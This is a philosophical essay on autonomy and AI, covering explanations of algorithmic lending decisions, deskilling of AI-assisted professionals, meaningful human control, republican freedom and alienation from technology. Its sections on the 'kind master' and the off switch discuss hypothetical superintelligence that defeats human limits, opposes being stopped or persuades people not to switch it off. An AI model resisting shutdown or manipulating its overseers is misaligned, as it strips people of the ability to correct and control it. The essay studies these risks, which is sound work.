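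The lending model that makes fewer errors may not be the better one for applicants. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and that a bank can choose between a simple model and an opaque one. Both correctly refuse the other 300. The simple model also wrongly refuses 60 people who would have repaid, and the opaque one wrongly refuses 40. With the opaque model, the bank lends to 20 more people, and a loan does more for someone's agency than an explanation of why she didn't get one. But the 340 people it refuses get no reliable account of what to change, and many of the 300 it rightly refused might have qualified in a year or two if they had known.

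Explanations can also make decisions less accurate by changing how people behave. If the applicant learns that she needs $10,000 in her account, she can borrow $6,000 from her sister and return it after she applies. She will have met the criterion without becoming any more likely to repay the bank. Vaassen gives a similar example, in which bored students join a debating club because they learn that GOV-1 rewards membership. He also admits that publishing the criteria may mostly help people who can afford to meet them. Vredenburgh's partial answer is to tell people what makes borrowers able to repay, which encourages them to work on that. The answer is partial because she also wants institutions to disclose their rules, and an applicant in a hurry will focus on those.

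In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can give people the explanations they want, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Doing so would identify a model that refused too many good borrowers or treated some groups worse than others, but it would not help the student facing GOV-1, because that system's outcomes are assumed to be excellent.

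Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity in principle erodes autonomy, but denies that using an unexplainable system for an important decision must be an attack on people's dignity. Lack of explanation can sometimes be justified, perhaps in the allocation of donor organs. If an opaque system matched organs to patients so well that more patients survived, a patient would lose little by not knowing how to improve her place on the list, since she could hardly change her blood type or the state of her liver. She would still have reason to want someone to check that the system treated patients fairly.

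This suggests a narrower version of P1, the premise that leading one's own life requires understanding and influencing what shapes it. Under this version, a person needs an explanation of a decision when a lot depends on it, she can't easily go elsewhere, and there is something she could change or challenge. Even then, Vaassen claims only that the explanation is valuable as a means. An adviser who had seen hundreds of applications and could reliably tell her what to do would help her nearly as much.

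### The person who decides with AI help

The bank's refusal doesn't change the applicant's values, and she still wants a bakery. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. A person has authenticity when her beliefs, values and reasons are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion, and agency when she can act on them and has real options. The refusal is a problem for the applicant's agency. If a feed of recommended videos gradually changes what someone wants, the problem is with her authenticity, and telling her which factors produced the recommendations might not solve it. Prunkl argues that to establish whether a system manipulates users, researchers have to find out whether users endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect on them, and that watching how users behave is not enough.

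A loan officer who decides with the help of a model can have both problems. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines how AI support affects the autonomy that people in this position, including doctors, judges and financial professionals, have within their own field of skill. It divides that autonomy into competence and authenticity.

A lack of warning signs threatens the loan officer's competence while she is using the system. People can see a crack in a shovel, and a radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during a scan and knows that the image will be poor. But when the model recommends refusing a loan, the recommendation looks the same whether the model's data included many similar applicants or hardly any. The officer can't tell when to accept the recommendation and when to stop and think, so she may trust it too much or too little. The model's confidence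 score is not a dependable guide, since small changes to the input can produce answers that are badly wrong but score high on confidence. According to Buijsman and colleagues, the popular techniques for explaining AI outputs have so far done little to help users decide which outputs to reject.

If she rarely assesses an application without the model, she may over the years get worse at it and become less confident when she disagrees. Buijsman and colleagues don't regard every such loss as harmful. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters, because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easier to spot. A programmer who can no longer write some code unaided may still achieve more of what she wants. The loss is worse when someone's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. It also affects the applicant, because her right to have a person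 reconsider her case gives her little protection if that person can no longer judge it independently.

The officer's values may shift as well. After a few years of recommendations that mark down people with several part-time jobs, she may come to think of such people as unreliable without deciding to. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with the help of an opinionated AI assistant and moved towards its opinions, mostly without noticing that it had any. They hold that a change of values can be authentic only if the person is at least able to become aware of it, because otherwise she can't ask whether it fits who she is. This condition may be too strict, since people also absorb values from parents and colleagues without noticing, as an officer might become strict after training under a strict manager. The scale of the influence could be new, because one model can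 move thousands of officers in the same direction and leave none of them with a colleague who sees it differently.

Much depends on how an institution sets up the work. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a system that uses a patient's medication purchases to estimate whether he may be addicted to opioids. Those purchases can include painkillers for his pet. If the doctor were told that some of the prescriptions came from a vet, she would have reason to doubt the estimate, even without knowing how the system works inside. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images separately, in place of the usual two radiologists, and either could send a patient for further tests. The screening became more sensitive and took less work, and the radiologist kept using her full skill because her job wasn't to correct the machine.

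Algorithms can also strengthen autonomy. The Cosmos Institute essay *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* places technologies on a scale by how they affect a person's judgement. Some extend what she can do or arrange the options in front of her. Others produce imitations of her judgement for her to choose from, or replace it by acting without her. The same language model can fall anywhere on this scale, depending on how someone uses it. If the applicant asks one to explain the bank's published lending rules and help her draft an appeal, it extends her ability to speak for herself. Vredenburgh allows that for some decisions the free expert could be an AI system. But if the applicant asks the language model why the bank refused her, and it has no access to the bank's model or records, its answer is only a guess.

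## What control is, and whether a kind master takes it away

A bank that explains why it refused a loan gives the applicant no power over its lending model. P1 requires influence as well as understanding, and some forms of influence are much stronger than others.

The strongest form of control is steering, as when a cyclist decides what the bicycle does from one second to the next. A taxi passenger only sets the goal, by naming an address, and leaves the driving to someone else. A person with a veto can stop a step but can't replace it with a better one. Correction comes after the step, when some of the damage may be permanent. Leaving is the weakest form, because it ends a person's own dealings with a system without changing how the system treats everyone else.

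The order is rough, because a weak form of control that is easy to use can be worth more than a strong one that is hard to use. Take a pensioner who keeps his savings in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list. He can't steer the fund or veto its purchase of tobacco shares, but he can sell his holding on any working day and put the money elsewhere. A voter, by contrast, helps to set her country's goals and can help to remove a government that has made mistakes, but hers is one vote among millions, and she can leave only by emigrating.

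An airline passenger loses most of her control when the plane takes off. Before then, she chooses her destination when she buys her ticket, and she can still walk away at the gate. In the air she can't steer the plane, veto a change of course or get out, and if it lands in the wrong city she can only complain afterwards. Yet few people would say that eight hours without control have reduced her agency, since the flight takes her where she wanted to go.

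An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching for flights, comparing them and paying. Its user sets the goal in a sentence or two. She has a veto if the agent is set to ask before it acts. She can correct some mistakes, for example by deleting a draft, but she may never recover a payment to a fraudster. If the agent asks her to approve 200 steps and she clicks "yes" to all of them without reading, she formally has a veto, but in practice she has only set the goal.

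### Control without understanding, and the reverse

Drivers who know nothing about engines control their cars well enough to get to work. An astronomer can calculate to the second when next year's eclipse will begin, but can't delay it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of control that fits both cases. People have control if they can choose realistic goals whose outcome isn't already settled, and can then reliably achieve them. A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what she wants without controlling anything, because it will rise whatever anybody does. Winning the lottery isn't control either, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating.

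Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, and a delivery company in a snowstorm has to meet all of them. It has to be able to change its plans when snow closes a road. It has to find out about the closure, choose another route and give the order. It needs enough trucks and time for the detour. And it needs drivers whose own aims fit delivering the parcels. The company controls its deliveries even though the drivers do the steering. The drivers control their trucks, although they didn't design the brakes and can only check them, use them and report faults.

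Control does require some understanding. Chin and colleagues borrow from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, the principle that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever they are trying to influence. A driver has to know that a truck takes longer to stop on ice, but not why. This is operating knowledge, the same kind of understanding that agency needs.

Official definitions of losing control to AI are about control over the AI itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people can still get what they care about, such as food, friendship and decent public services. On their view, people can lose control without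 any AI gaining it. For example, fake evidence is now easy to generate and hard to check, so a court could lose its ability to establish the facts even if every AI system involved did what its user asked.

This is a useful correction, but the definition has a gap. Suppose a person sets her own goals and reliably achieves them, but only because someone far more powerful has chosen not to stop her. If "reliably" means only that she usually succeeds, she is in control by this definition.

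### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and diplomats had already argued over what counts as control of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but they lacked a detailed account of what that meant. It had to mean more than having a person present, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little of it.

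In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that a change in either would change its behavior. Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that identified enemy soldiers in a similar way might pass every test and then fire on the wrong people.

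Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system is able to understand what it can do and realises that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the technology and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody meets the condition, even though everyone means well. They care about the condition not only for assigning blame, but also because a person who knows the danger and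 feels answerable for it has a reason to prevent the harm. The condition is hard to meet for advanced AI. The developers come closest, and they describe their own understanding as incomplete.

The two conditions explain how people can control a system without steering it. An airliner on autopilot can be under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons of its crew and of the people who wrote the safety rules, and if some of them understand its limits. Designers can also change the surroundings, so a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could meet the tracking condition on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

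But the account doesn't specify whose reasons the system must follow, as long as they are human. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. That control doesn't protect the people in the target area. Someone who wants to lead her own life needs to know not only that a human being is in charge, but also what she could do if that person, or a machine, acted against her.

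### The kind master

A slave may have a kind master who lets him choose his work, his friends and how he spends his evenings, and never gives him an order. The slave has agency and perhaps even autonomy, but only by permission that the master could withdraw at any time.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person with a kind master is unfree. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as non-domination. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, he writes that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. He compares the kind master to a rider who lets a bridled horse go where it likes but can rein it in at any time.

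Power is arbitrary in Pettit's sense if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. It need not be random or cruel. This definition lets Pettit distinguish a master from a government. A tax office interferes with people far more than the kind master does, but in a well-ordered republic they can challenge its decisions and vote out the politicians who write its rules.

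In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) applies this idea to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if people were lucky, such machines might "decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since worked on making a superintelligence friendly, so that it takes account of human interests. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". His argument has four steps.

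1. People should want to be free, and being free means that nobody dominates them.
2. Whoever can interfere in people's choices, without their being able to check that power, dominates them, however kind it is.
3. A friendly superintelligence would have such power over everyone.
4. So it would dominate everyone, and people have strong reason not to create it.

Sparrow supports the first step by describing what domination does to people. Employees with a capricious boss learn to guess what he wants and avoid annoying him, and they find it hard to make plans while worrying about how he will react. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to pander to it much as dogs do to their owners.

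The second step excludes the benevolent dictator. Even a ruler who consults everyone and explains every decision leaves people unfree if he can go ahead without convincing them. In Sparrow's phrase, power must be "hostage to reason", so that a ruler who fails to convince people cannot go ahead. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it.

The third step comes from the literature on AI risk, much of which assumes that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion about whether anyone will build one, and his conclusion is conditional. But anyone who worries about superintelligence enough to want it friendly has already accepted many of the premises his argument needs.

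### With and without an off switch

Suppose that a superintelligence runs the hospitals, the power supply and most businesses, and always does what people would want. It has no off switch, and it could change its mind. Sparrow would clearly call it a master, because people's freedom depends on a disposition they can't influence. Doing what people would want is also difficult when they want different things, and a machine that followed the majority could be a master to everybody else.

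Now suppose the machine can't change its mind, because its designers somehow made sure it would never want to harm people. Sparrow's position is less clear here. He argues that a guarantee of good behaviour would not be enough, because the machine could still harm people if it wanted to. But he also says that people would remain free if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. That design makes no difference if freedom depends on what the machine could do if it wanted to. If freedom depends instead on what the machine could actually come to do, a reliable guarantee should be enough too.

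Sparrow also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He points out that fixing its desires would fix its idea of what is good for people, which might not match theirs, and he wonders whether something that can't form certain desires is an agent at all. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents. Fixing a machine's desires might also wrong the machine. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems come to matter morally, shaping their desires to make them willing servants would impair their autonomy.

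A working off switch changes this conclusion. If people can stop the machine when it fails to convince them, they have a check on its power, even if they never use it. But the switch has to work even when the machine opposes being stopped. If it works only because the machine is friendly enough to allow it, people still depend on the goodwill of a kind master.

It also matters who holds the off switch and what happens when someone uses it. If one company holds it, that company could become people's master even if the machine no longer is. If switching the machine off would make the hospitals and the power supply fail within an hour, nobody will dare to do it. And a machine that could persuade people of anything could persuade them not to use the switch. A working off switch therefore requires both good engineering and alternatives that are ready to take over from the machine.

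### Replies to Sparrow

A flood can destroy a town without dominating it, because a flood has no will for the townspeople to please. A superintelligence might also lack a will, in which case it could be dangerous but not a master. That depends partly on what a will is. Chin and colleagues are prepared to treat an AI as setting goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. If a machine pursued aims, predicted how people would react and chose how to deal with them, people would have the same reasons to flatter it as they have to flatter a human master.

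Even if the machine has no will, the people who run it do. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media already threaten republican freedom, since they can influence people's thoughts and behaviour without their noticing and give them little power in return. We can see this as domination without believing that a video feed wants anything. The reply therefore shifts the charge of domination from the machine to its owners, whom ordinary politics has a better chance of dealing with.

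Another reply is that institutions can check powers that no individual could. The airline passenger can't do anything about the pilot during the flight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he would have to answer to the airline, the aviation authority and the courts if he diverted the plane for his own purposes. Similarly, millions of voters can remove a government that none of them could stop alone. So people can be free from domination without controlling the power themselves, or even having a personal veto, as long as somebody reliable can act for them.

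This reply works for any AI that institutions could still defeat. Sparrow's third step rules it out for a superintelligence, because he assumes that nobody could overrule one. Even with weaker AI, the balance of power can shift gradually, since, as Chin and colleagues observe, those in power can also use AI against the people who are supposed to check them. "Whether a society can still steer itself" examines how far this has gone. On the other hand, Luck notes that Pettit himself wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain a republic free of domination. A superintelligence might protect people from employers, officials and violent husbands far better than any court does. They would then have one master instead of many, and some might reasonably prefer that.

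People also hand over control freely, and often gain by it. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", that people may have to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. On this model, a superintelligence would resemble a civil service, which works out how to do what voters have decided. Giving up control may even be good in itself, as "The case that a meaningful life needs limits to control" discusses. But the shepherd can call off his dog, and the pensioner can sell his fund. Someone who hands over control permanently makes a free choice that ends his power to make similar choices, and he can't make that choice for his neighbours or for people not yet born.

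Luck's own reply is that freedom from domination isn't always worth having. He points out that Sparrow's reasons apply equally to God, who could interfere in anyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should hope that even a perfectly good God doesn't exist. Luck thinks many people will find this hard to believe, and suggests that they should want as much freedom as they can have while still allowing someone to step in for the right reasons. Parents, for instance, have unchecked power over many of their children's choices, and the political philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

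To show that the same could hold for adults, Luck imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a threat. A superintelligence that can't act against people's interests lets this happen, while one that can act against them stops it. The second future is plainly better. The example shows that domination can prevent something worse. Sparrow hardly needs to deny this, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become pets. But the example doesn't show that people should build a dominator before they know what it will consider right. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. The comparison with God has the same limit, since people don't have to decide whether to create God and can't get the design wrong.

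The deepest disagreement is about the first step. The rival view, which Isaiah Berlin made famous as negative liberty, is that a person is free as long as nobody actually prevents her from doing what she wants. The kind master's slave is then free wherever the master doesn't interfere. Sparrow suspects that this view appeals to people who write about friendly AI partly because technology companies and their founders, who have great power over their users, pay for much of the research. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

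A defender of negative liberty can explain most of what is wrong with having a kind master. The master may die, lose his money or change his mind, so the slave has to live with the chance of interference. The greater that chance, the less freedom he can count on. This explains why he flatters his master and finds it hard to make plans. On this view, non-domination is instrumentally valuable because it protects people from interference. Pettit and Sparrow make the constitutive claim that being free from a master is part of what freedom is.

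The two views give the same advice about any AI that people are likely to build soon, because nobody can promise that it will never turn against them. They disagree only about a superintelligence that everyone knows for certain will never interfere wrongly. People would have no reason to flatter such a machine or to fear for their plans, but they would still lack the standing of people who could enforce a refusal. It is hard to settle whether that is a loss of freedom or only of pride. A person could reasonably accept the loss in exchange for a cure for her child's illness, and still reasonably object if someone else made the exchange for her.

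## Alienation from tools and devices

People are alienated from their work, tools or society when they cannot make their relation to it their own. A weaver who owns her loom, her house and the cloth she sells has no master, but several philosophers think she could still be alienated from her loom, either because she has no idea how it works or because it leaves her nothing to do. These philosophers disagree about what causes alienation, and so about what would cure it.

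### Ownership or ignorance

Karl Marx described the alienation of factory workers in manuscripts he wrote in Paris in 1844. A worker makes things that belong to somebody else, and he works only because he needs the wage. Marx concluded that the worker is estranged from his product and from his own activity, since he feels at home only when he isn't working. He is also estranged from other people and from what Marx called "species-being", the human capacity to make things freely and consciously.

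In *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that a craftsman uses his tool, while in a factory the machine uses the worker. A hand spinner decides how fast to turn the wheel, but a worwho tends a spinning machine has to keep up with it and tie the threads that break. Marx had written in his notebooks of 1857–58 that the science built into such a machine is not in the worker's mind and confronts him as an alien power. But he thought the underlying problem was that the workers didn't own the machines. Workers who owned the mill could slow the machines down and go home earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* points out that Marx did not blame the steam engine or the spinning mill for the evils of capitalism, and that he expected technical progress to help bring about communism.

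The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon doubted that ownership would be enough to end workers' alienation. In *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, Barthélémy (2012) explains that Simondon saw a more basic alienation, both physical and mental, beneath the economic one. The craftsman had carried and directed his tools, but the machine took over that role and the worker became its assistant. He remains its assistant even if the state buys the factory. The sociologist Georges Friedmann made the same argument at about the same time, and insisted that workers in communist countries were also alienated in this way.

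Simondon thought that the strongest cause of alienation in the modern world was ignorance of the machine, or "the non-knowledge of its nature and its essence" (quoted in Benabdallah and Peek, 2024). He thought this ignorance was alienating because machines contain human thought. In *On the mode of existence of technical objects* (1958, English translation 2017), he argues that a working machine presupposes an act of invention, a mental operation of the same order as scientific knowledge. Someone who learns how a pump works is following its inventor's thought, while someone who knows only how to switch it on treats that thought as something foreign. On this view, a factory owner who knows only how much his machines earn may be as alienated as his workers.

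Simondon wanted to keep machines and have them do the repetitive work while people repaired, connected and coordinated them, much as a conductor coordinates an orchestra. He also wanted schools to have workshops where pupils could study how machines work without having to produce anything with them. According to *Introduction to Simondon*, he thought modern culture had become a "system of defence against technics", and he hoped this teaching would bring technology back into culture.

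*Overcoming Simondonian Alienation* (2022) objects that Simondon underestimates economic and political causes. A worker who understood every gear of the spinning machine would still have to keep up with it for twelve hours a day. Simondon's reasoning also applies poorly to modern AI, because nobody thought out the inner workings of a language model. A user who came to understand them would learn something remarkable, but she wouldn't be following an inventor's thought.

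### Skill and choice

The social critic Ivan Illich cared less about whether people understood their tools than about whose purposes the tools served. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he called a tool convivial if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen, without stopping others from doing the same. One of his examples was the telephone. Hardly any callers know how a telephone exchange works, but they decide whom to ring and what to say, and no official can decide it for them.

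Illich's standard example of the opposite was the car. Once a city such as Los Angeles has spread out to suit drivers, people who would rather walk can no longer reach their jobs or the shops on foot. Illich called this a "radical monopoly", because a whole type of product, rather than one brand, has crowded out other ways of meeting a need. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), he estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. The calculation is polemical, since many people would have worked those hours anyway and spent the money on something else. But Illich's main point doesn't depend on it, and applies even to a mechanic who understands every part of his car but still can't walk to work.

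In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the American philosopher Albert Borgmann examined technology in the home by comparing a hearth with central heating. A family with a hearth had to cut wood, carry it in, light the fire and keep it going, and each member shared in the work. They learned skills from one another, felt the seasons change and gathered in the one warm room. Central heating provides the warmth without any of this. Its machinery is out of sight in the basement, and its users only have to turn a dial.

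Borgmann called this pattern the device paradigm. A device separates a commodity, such as warmth, from the effort, skill and company that used to come with it. The better the device, the less its users have to do or know. Borgmann thought that people who live mainly among devices become consumers of results and lose their engagement with the world. He recommended that they keep their devices but protect some "focal practices" (*focus* is Latin for hearth), such as preparing a proper meal and eating it together.

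The family around the hearth couldn't have explained the chemistry of combustion, but they had rich, practised operating knowledge, such as which logs burned slowly and how to revive a dying fire. On Borgmann's account, then, a device takes away skill and shared work, and any loss of mechanistic understanding is incidental.

### Technology that sets its own course

Many writers have attributed changes that nobody decided on, such as the decline of walking in Los Angeles, to technology itself. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) uses the title phrase for all views that technology has escaped human control. He took the idea mainly from Jacques Ellul, a French thinker who wrote about "technique", meaning the totality of rationally chosen methods that are as efficient as possible at a given time, in every field of activity, including office procedures and advertising as well as engines.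 Ellul thought that technique obeys its own laws, and that once a more efficient method exists, people have to adopt it or lose to those who do. He concluded that technical autonomy leaves no room for human autonomy.

People can choose every step and still produce an outcome that none of them chose. So the idea of autonomous technology doesn't require machines to develop wills of their own, a possibility that Winner reports the political theorist George Kateb scoffed at. Vredenburgh, in *Freedom at Work*, gives the example of an American magazine's college rankings, which count athletic facilities as one sign of student welfare. Many universities have built more and better facilities to move up the list, although the money could often have done more for students elsewhere. A university president who ignored the rankings would risk losing applicants.

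People can also use the idea as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, partly blamed runaway technology for the crimes of the Nazi regime, a defence that Winner rejects. The economist Seymour Melman objected that talk of people as captives of their weapons distracts from those who make the decisions. He wrote that people may be captives, "but only of other men". Winner admits that his approach is one-sided but defends it as a way to raise questions that more ordinary talk about politics and technology tends to miss.

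Much of this disagreement disappears once a writer specifies who has lost control. In *Technology and Human Existence*, Byrne distinguishes technologies that no single person can control, those that no single group can control, and those that humanity as a whole can't control. No single university president can change the rankings, but a hundred universities could refuse to supply the data. Ellul's conclusion holds only if some technologies are beyond the control of everyone acting together. Byrne says that logic alone can't settle whether any such technologies exist.

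### Making something one's own

Marx's account of alienation relies on a view of what human beings essentially are, and a sceptic can ask why making things should be more essential to them than playing or praying. The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tried to do without any such view in *Alienation*, published in German in 2005. She describes alienation as a "relation of relationlessness". An alienated person is still tied to her job, her city or her own past choices, but she can't appropriate them, which means making them her own by taking them up and shaping them. Appropriation in this sense doesn't depend on legal ownership. A tenant can appropriate a flat she doesn't own by living in it and arranging it to suit her, and a landlord may fail to appropriate the house he owns and lives in.

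Jaeggi describes a young academic who takes his first job, marries, moves to the suburbs, where it is cheaper to live, and then has a child. Every step is reasonable, but he comes to feel that his life is running by itself. On Jaeggi's account, the problem is how he relates to his own decisions, because he has never treated them as decisions. Nobody forced him, and he hasn't betrayed a true self that was there from the start. The same can happen to someone who keeps accepting the next update or app.

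Vredenburgh applies the idea of alienation to workplaces that use AI. She starts with a society that has become perfectly just because an algorithm allocates benefits and burdens and administers the laws. An infallible oracle tells the citizens that their society is just, but the algorithm is too complex for them to understand why. Vredenburgh thinks many readers will still find something objectionable about this society. Following Hegel, she distinguishes objective alienation, in which institutions fail to make people free, from subjective alienation, in which people can't grasp whether their institutions deserve support. The citizens suffer only from subjective alienation, because they can't endorse their society for reasons they understand.

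In her work on the right to explanation, Vredenburgh valued explanations as a means of self-advocacy. Here she claims that understanding one's institutions is itself part of taking a stand towards them. She compares a bad institution to a false friend, whom it is better to see through than to go on enjoying. This comparison supports knowing *that* something is bad, but the oracle's citizens already know that their society is good. They don't know why it is good, and Vredenburgh has a separate argument that they need to. Rules never cover every case, so a teacher who doesn't know what makes her school system just can't tell how to treat a pupil whose situation the rules didn't foresee. This is a good reason to want understanding, but it again treats understanding partly as a means, in this case to doing one's job well.

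The understanding Vredenburgh wants is mostly nontechnical. Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad, does small tasks for an online platform. When Uber's software can't match a driver's selfie to the photograph on file, perhaps because he has shaved off his beard, she is paid to judge whether the two pictures show the same man. People who do such tasks often don't know what larger project they are working on. Some label images without knowing that they are helping to build a database, let alone what it is for. The platforms usually give them no way to talk to one another, although many swap tips in online forums.

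Drivers have a similar problem. Vredenburgh reports that Uber hid the destination and fare until a driver had accepted a ride, and used misleading messages about demand to encourage drivers to stay available. A driver who wonders why he should go across town has no manager to ask. Vredenburgh concludes that isolation and managers' new means of control stop workers from understanding their work more than the complexity of the algorithms does. Ayesha would learn much more about why her job exists from a short note from Uber than from the complete code of the face-matching system.

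### A programmer and a cook

Suppose a programmer maintains the software that assigns shifts in a chain of shops. The software predicts how many customers will come and sets the shifts the night before, whether or not an employee can find a babysitter. Vredenburgh mentions such software as one way AI has made jobs worse. The programmer can trace every decision the software makes, but her employer won't let her change anything.

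She understands the software but spends her days running something she despises, which counts against Simondon's view that ignorance of the machine is the main cause of alienation. Vredenburgh would call her condition psychological alienation, in which a person's actions conflict with her values. Understanding the software has not removed this alienation, and may have made it more painful. Suppose that her employer lets her give staff two weeks' notice of their shifts. She would understand the software no better than before, but most of what alienated her would be gone. Her understanding still matters, because she used it to work out what to change. If her employer had refused, she could have told the shop staff what she knew and helped them to organise.

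A cook may love her oven but have no idea how its thermostat works. She knows that the back left corner runs hot, so she turns the bread after 20 minutes, and she can tell by the smell when it is nearly done. She hardly seems alienated from her oven. The oven is a device in Borgmann's sense, since it supplies heat at the turn of a dial, but her baking is the sort of practice he wanted to protect. Learning how the thermostat works might interest her without bringing her any closer to that practice.

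Suppose she replaces it with an oven that has a camera, recognises the dough and sets the temperature and time itself. The bread is just as good, and she still decides what to bake and when. If she bakes for pleasure, she has lost most of what she enjoyed, and knowing how the camera works wouldn't restore it. But if she bakes only because the children need bread by seven, she has gained half an hour.

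Skilled engagement therefore matters most where someone cares about the activity itself. It needs some control, since nobody can get better at adjusting a temperature she isn't allowed to change. For a system that governs other people's working days, the power to change it matters more, along with understanding its purpose well enough to judge whether it should change. Mechanistic understanding helps the programmer but makes little difference to the cook. Jaeggi's definition fits both women, because people can make something their own through skill or through a say in how it works. But it is so broad that nobody can use it to predict which of these will be missing. People also don't need to appropriate everything, and most live contentedly with a water heater they never think about.

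Appropriation takes time, which gives P4, the premise about slower deployment, some support that doesn't depend on anyone understanding the mechanism. The cook needed a winter of baking to find the hot corner. If the manufacturer moved it with a software update every month, she would always be a beginner, even if each version baked slightly better than the last. Users of language models face a similar problem when companies replace one model with another. A company could let people keep the version they know, which would address much of this complaint without slowing deployment.

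### Drudgery and redesign

Borgmann's hearth is more appealing to people who already have heating. Somebody had to get up in the cold to light it. People who carried water and scrubbed sheets by hand had plenty of bodily engagement with their tools, but few of them wanted it back once they had a tap and a washing machine. Byrne quotes a sketch of a professor writing an essay on "the undiluted evils of modern technology" in an air-conditioned studio, with a microfilmed papyrus on his desk, after flying to London, Paris and Cairo.

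The objection is strong against anyone who thinks that devices are bad in general. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan complicates it in *More Work for Mother* (1983), arguing that household technology in America relieved men and children of their chores more than it relieved housewives, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. But that is a reason to share the work differently, and hardly a reason to go back to washing clothes by hand. Borgmann can accept most of this, since he wanted to protect only practices that people would choose to build a life around, and laundry is not usually one of them.

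The critics tend to discuss technology as a single thing, which makes such distinctions harder to see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most nineteenth- and twentieth-century critics of technology had little first-hand knowledge of engineering and treated technology as a "black box". Simondon, who studied engines and turbines in detail, was an exception.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg agrees with the critics that modern technology often undermines autonomy, but denies that it has to. *Das Gestell and Human Autonomy* (Peck, 2015) describes his project as reshaping how technology fits into society so that it increases people's autonomy. Feenberg argues that technical requirements usually allow several designs, and that the choice among them depends on who has a say. One of his examples is Minitel, a small terminal that the French telephone service gave to households in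 the 1980s for looking up telephone numbers and other information. Users found ways to message one another, and messaging soon became one of its main uses. They changed what the system was for without needing to understand the network behind it.

This is a good answer to Ellul, and it suits the shift software, which a programmer could change in an afternoon if the shop staff had the power to insist on it. It helps Ayesha less, because she would first have to find the other people doing her job. Redesign can also be slow. Feenberg's example of success is the steamboat boiler, which American engineers knew how to make safer long before the law required it. By his account, people first proposed regulation in 1816, and it took effect in 1852, after explosions had killed or injured more than 5,000 people.

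## Whether a meaningful life requires achievement of one's own

P2 is the premise that a meaningful life requires leading one's own life. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine defends a strong version, that a life gains meaning to the extent that a person "freely and competently" achieves the aims she devotes it to. On this view, someone who devotes her life to an aim and fails to achieve it has given her life a purpose but no meaning.

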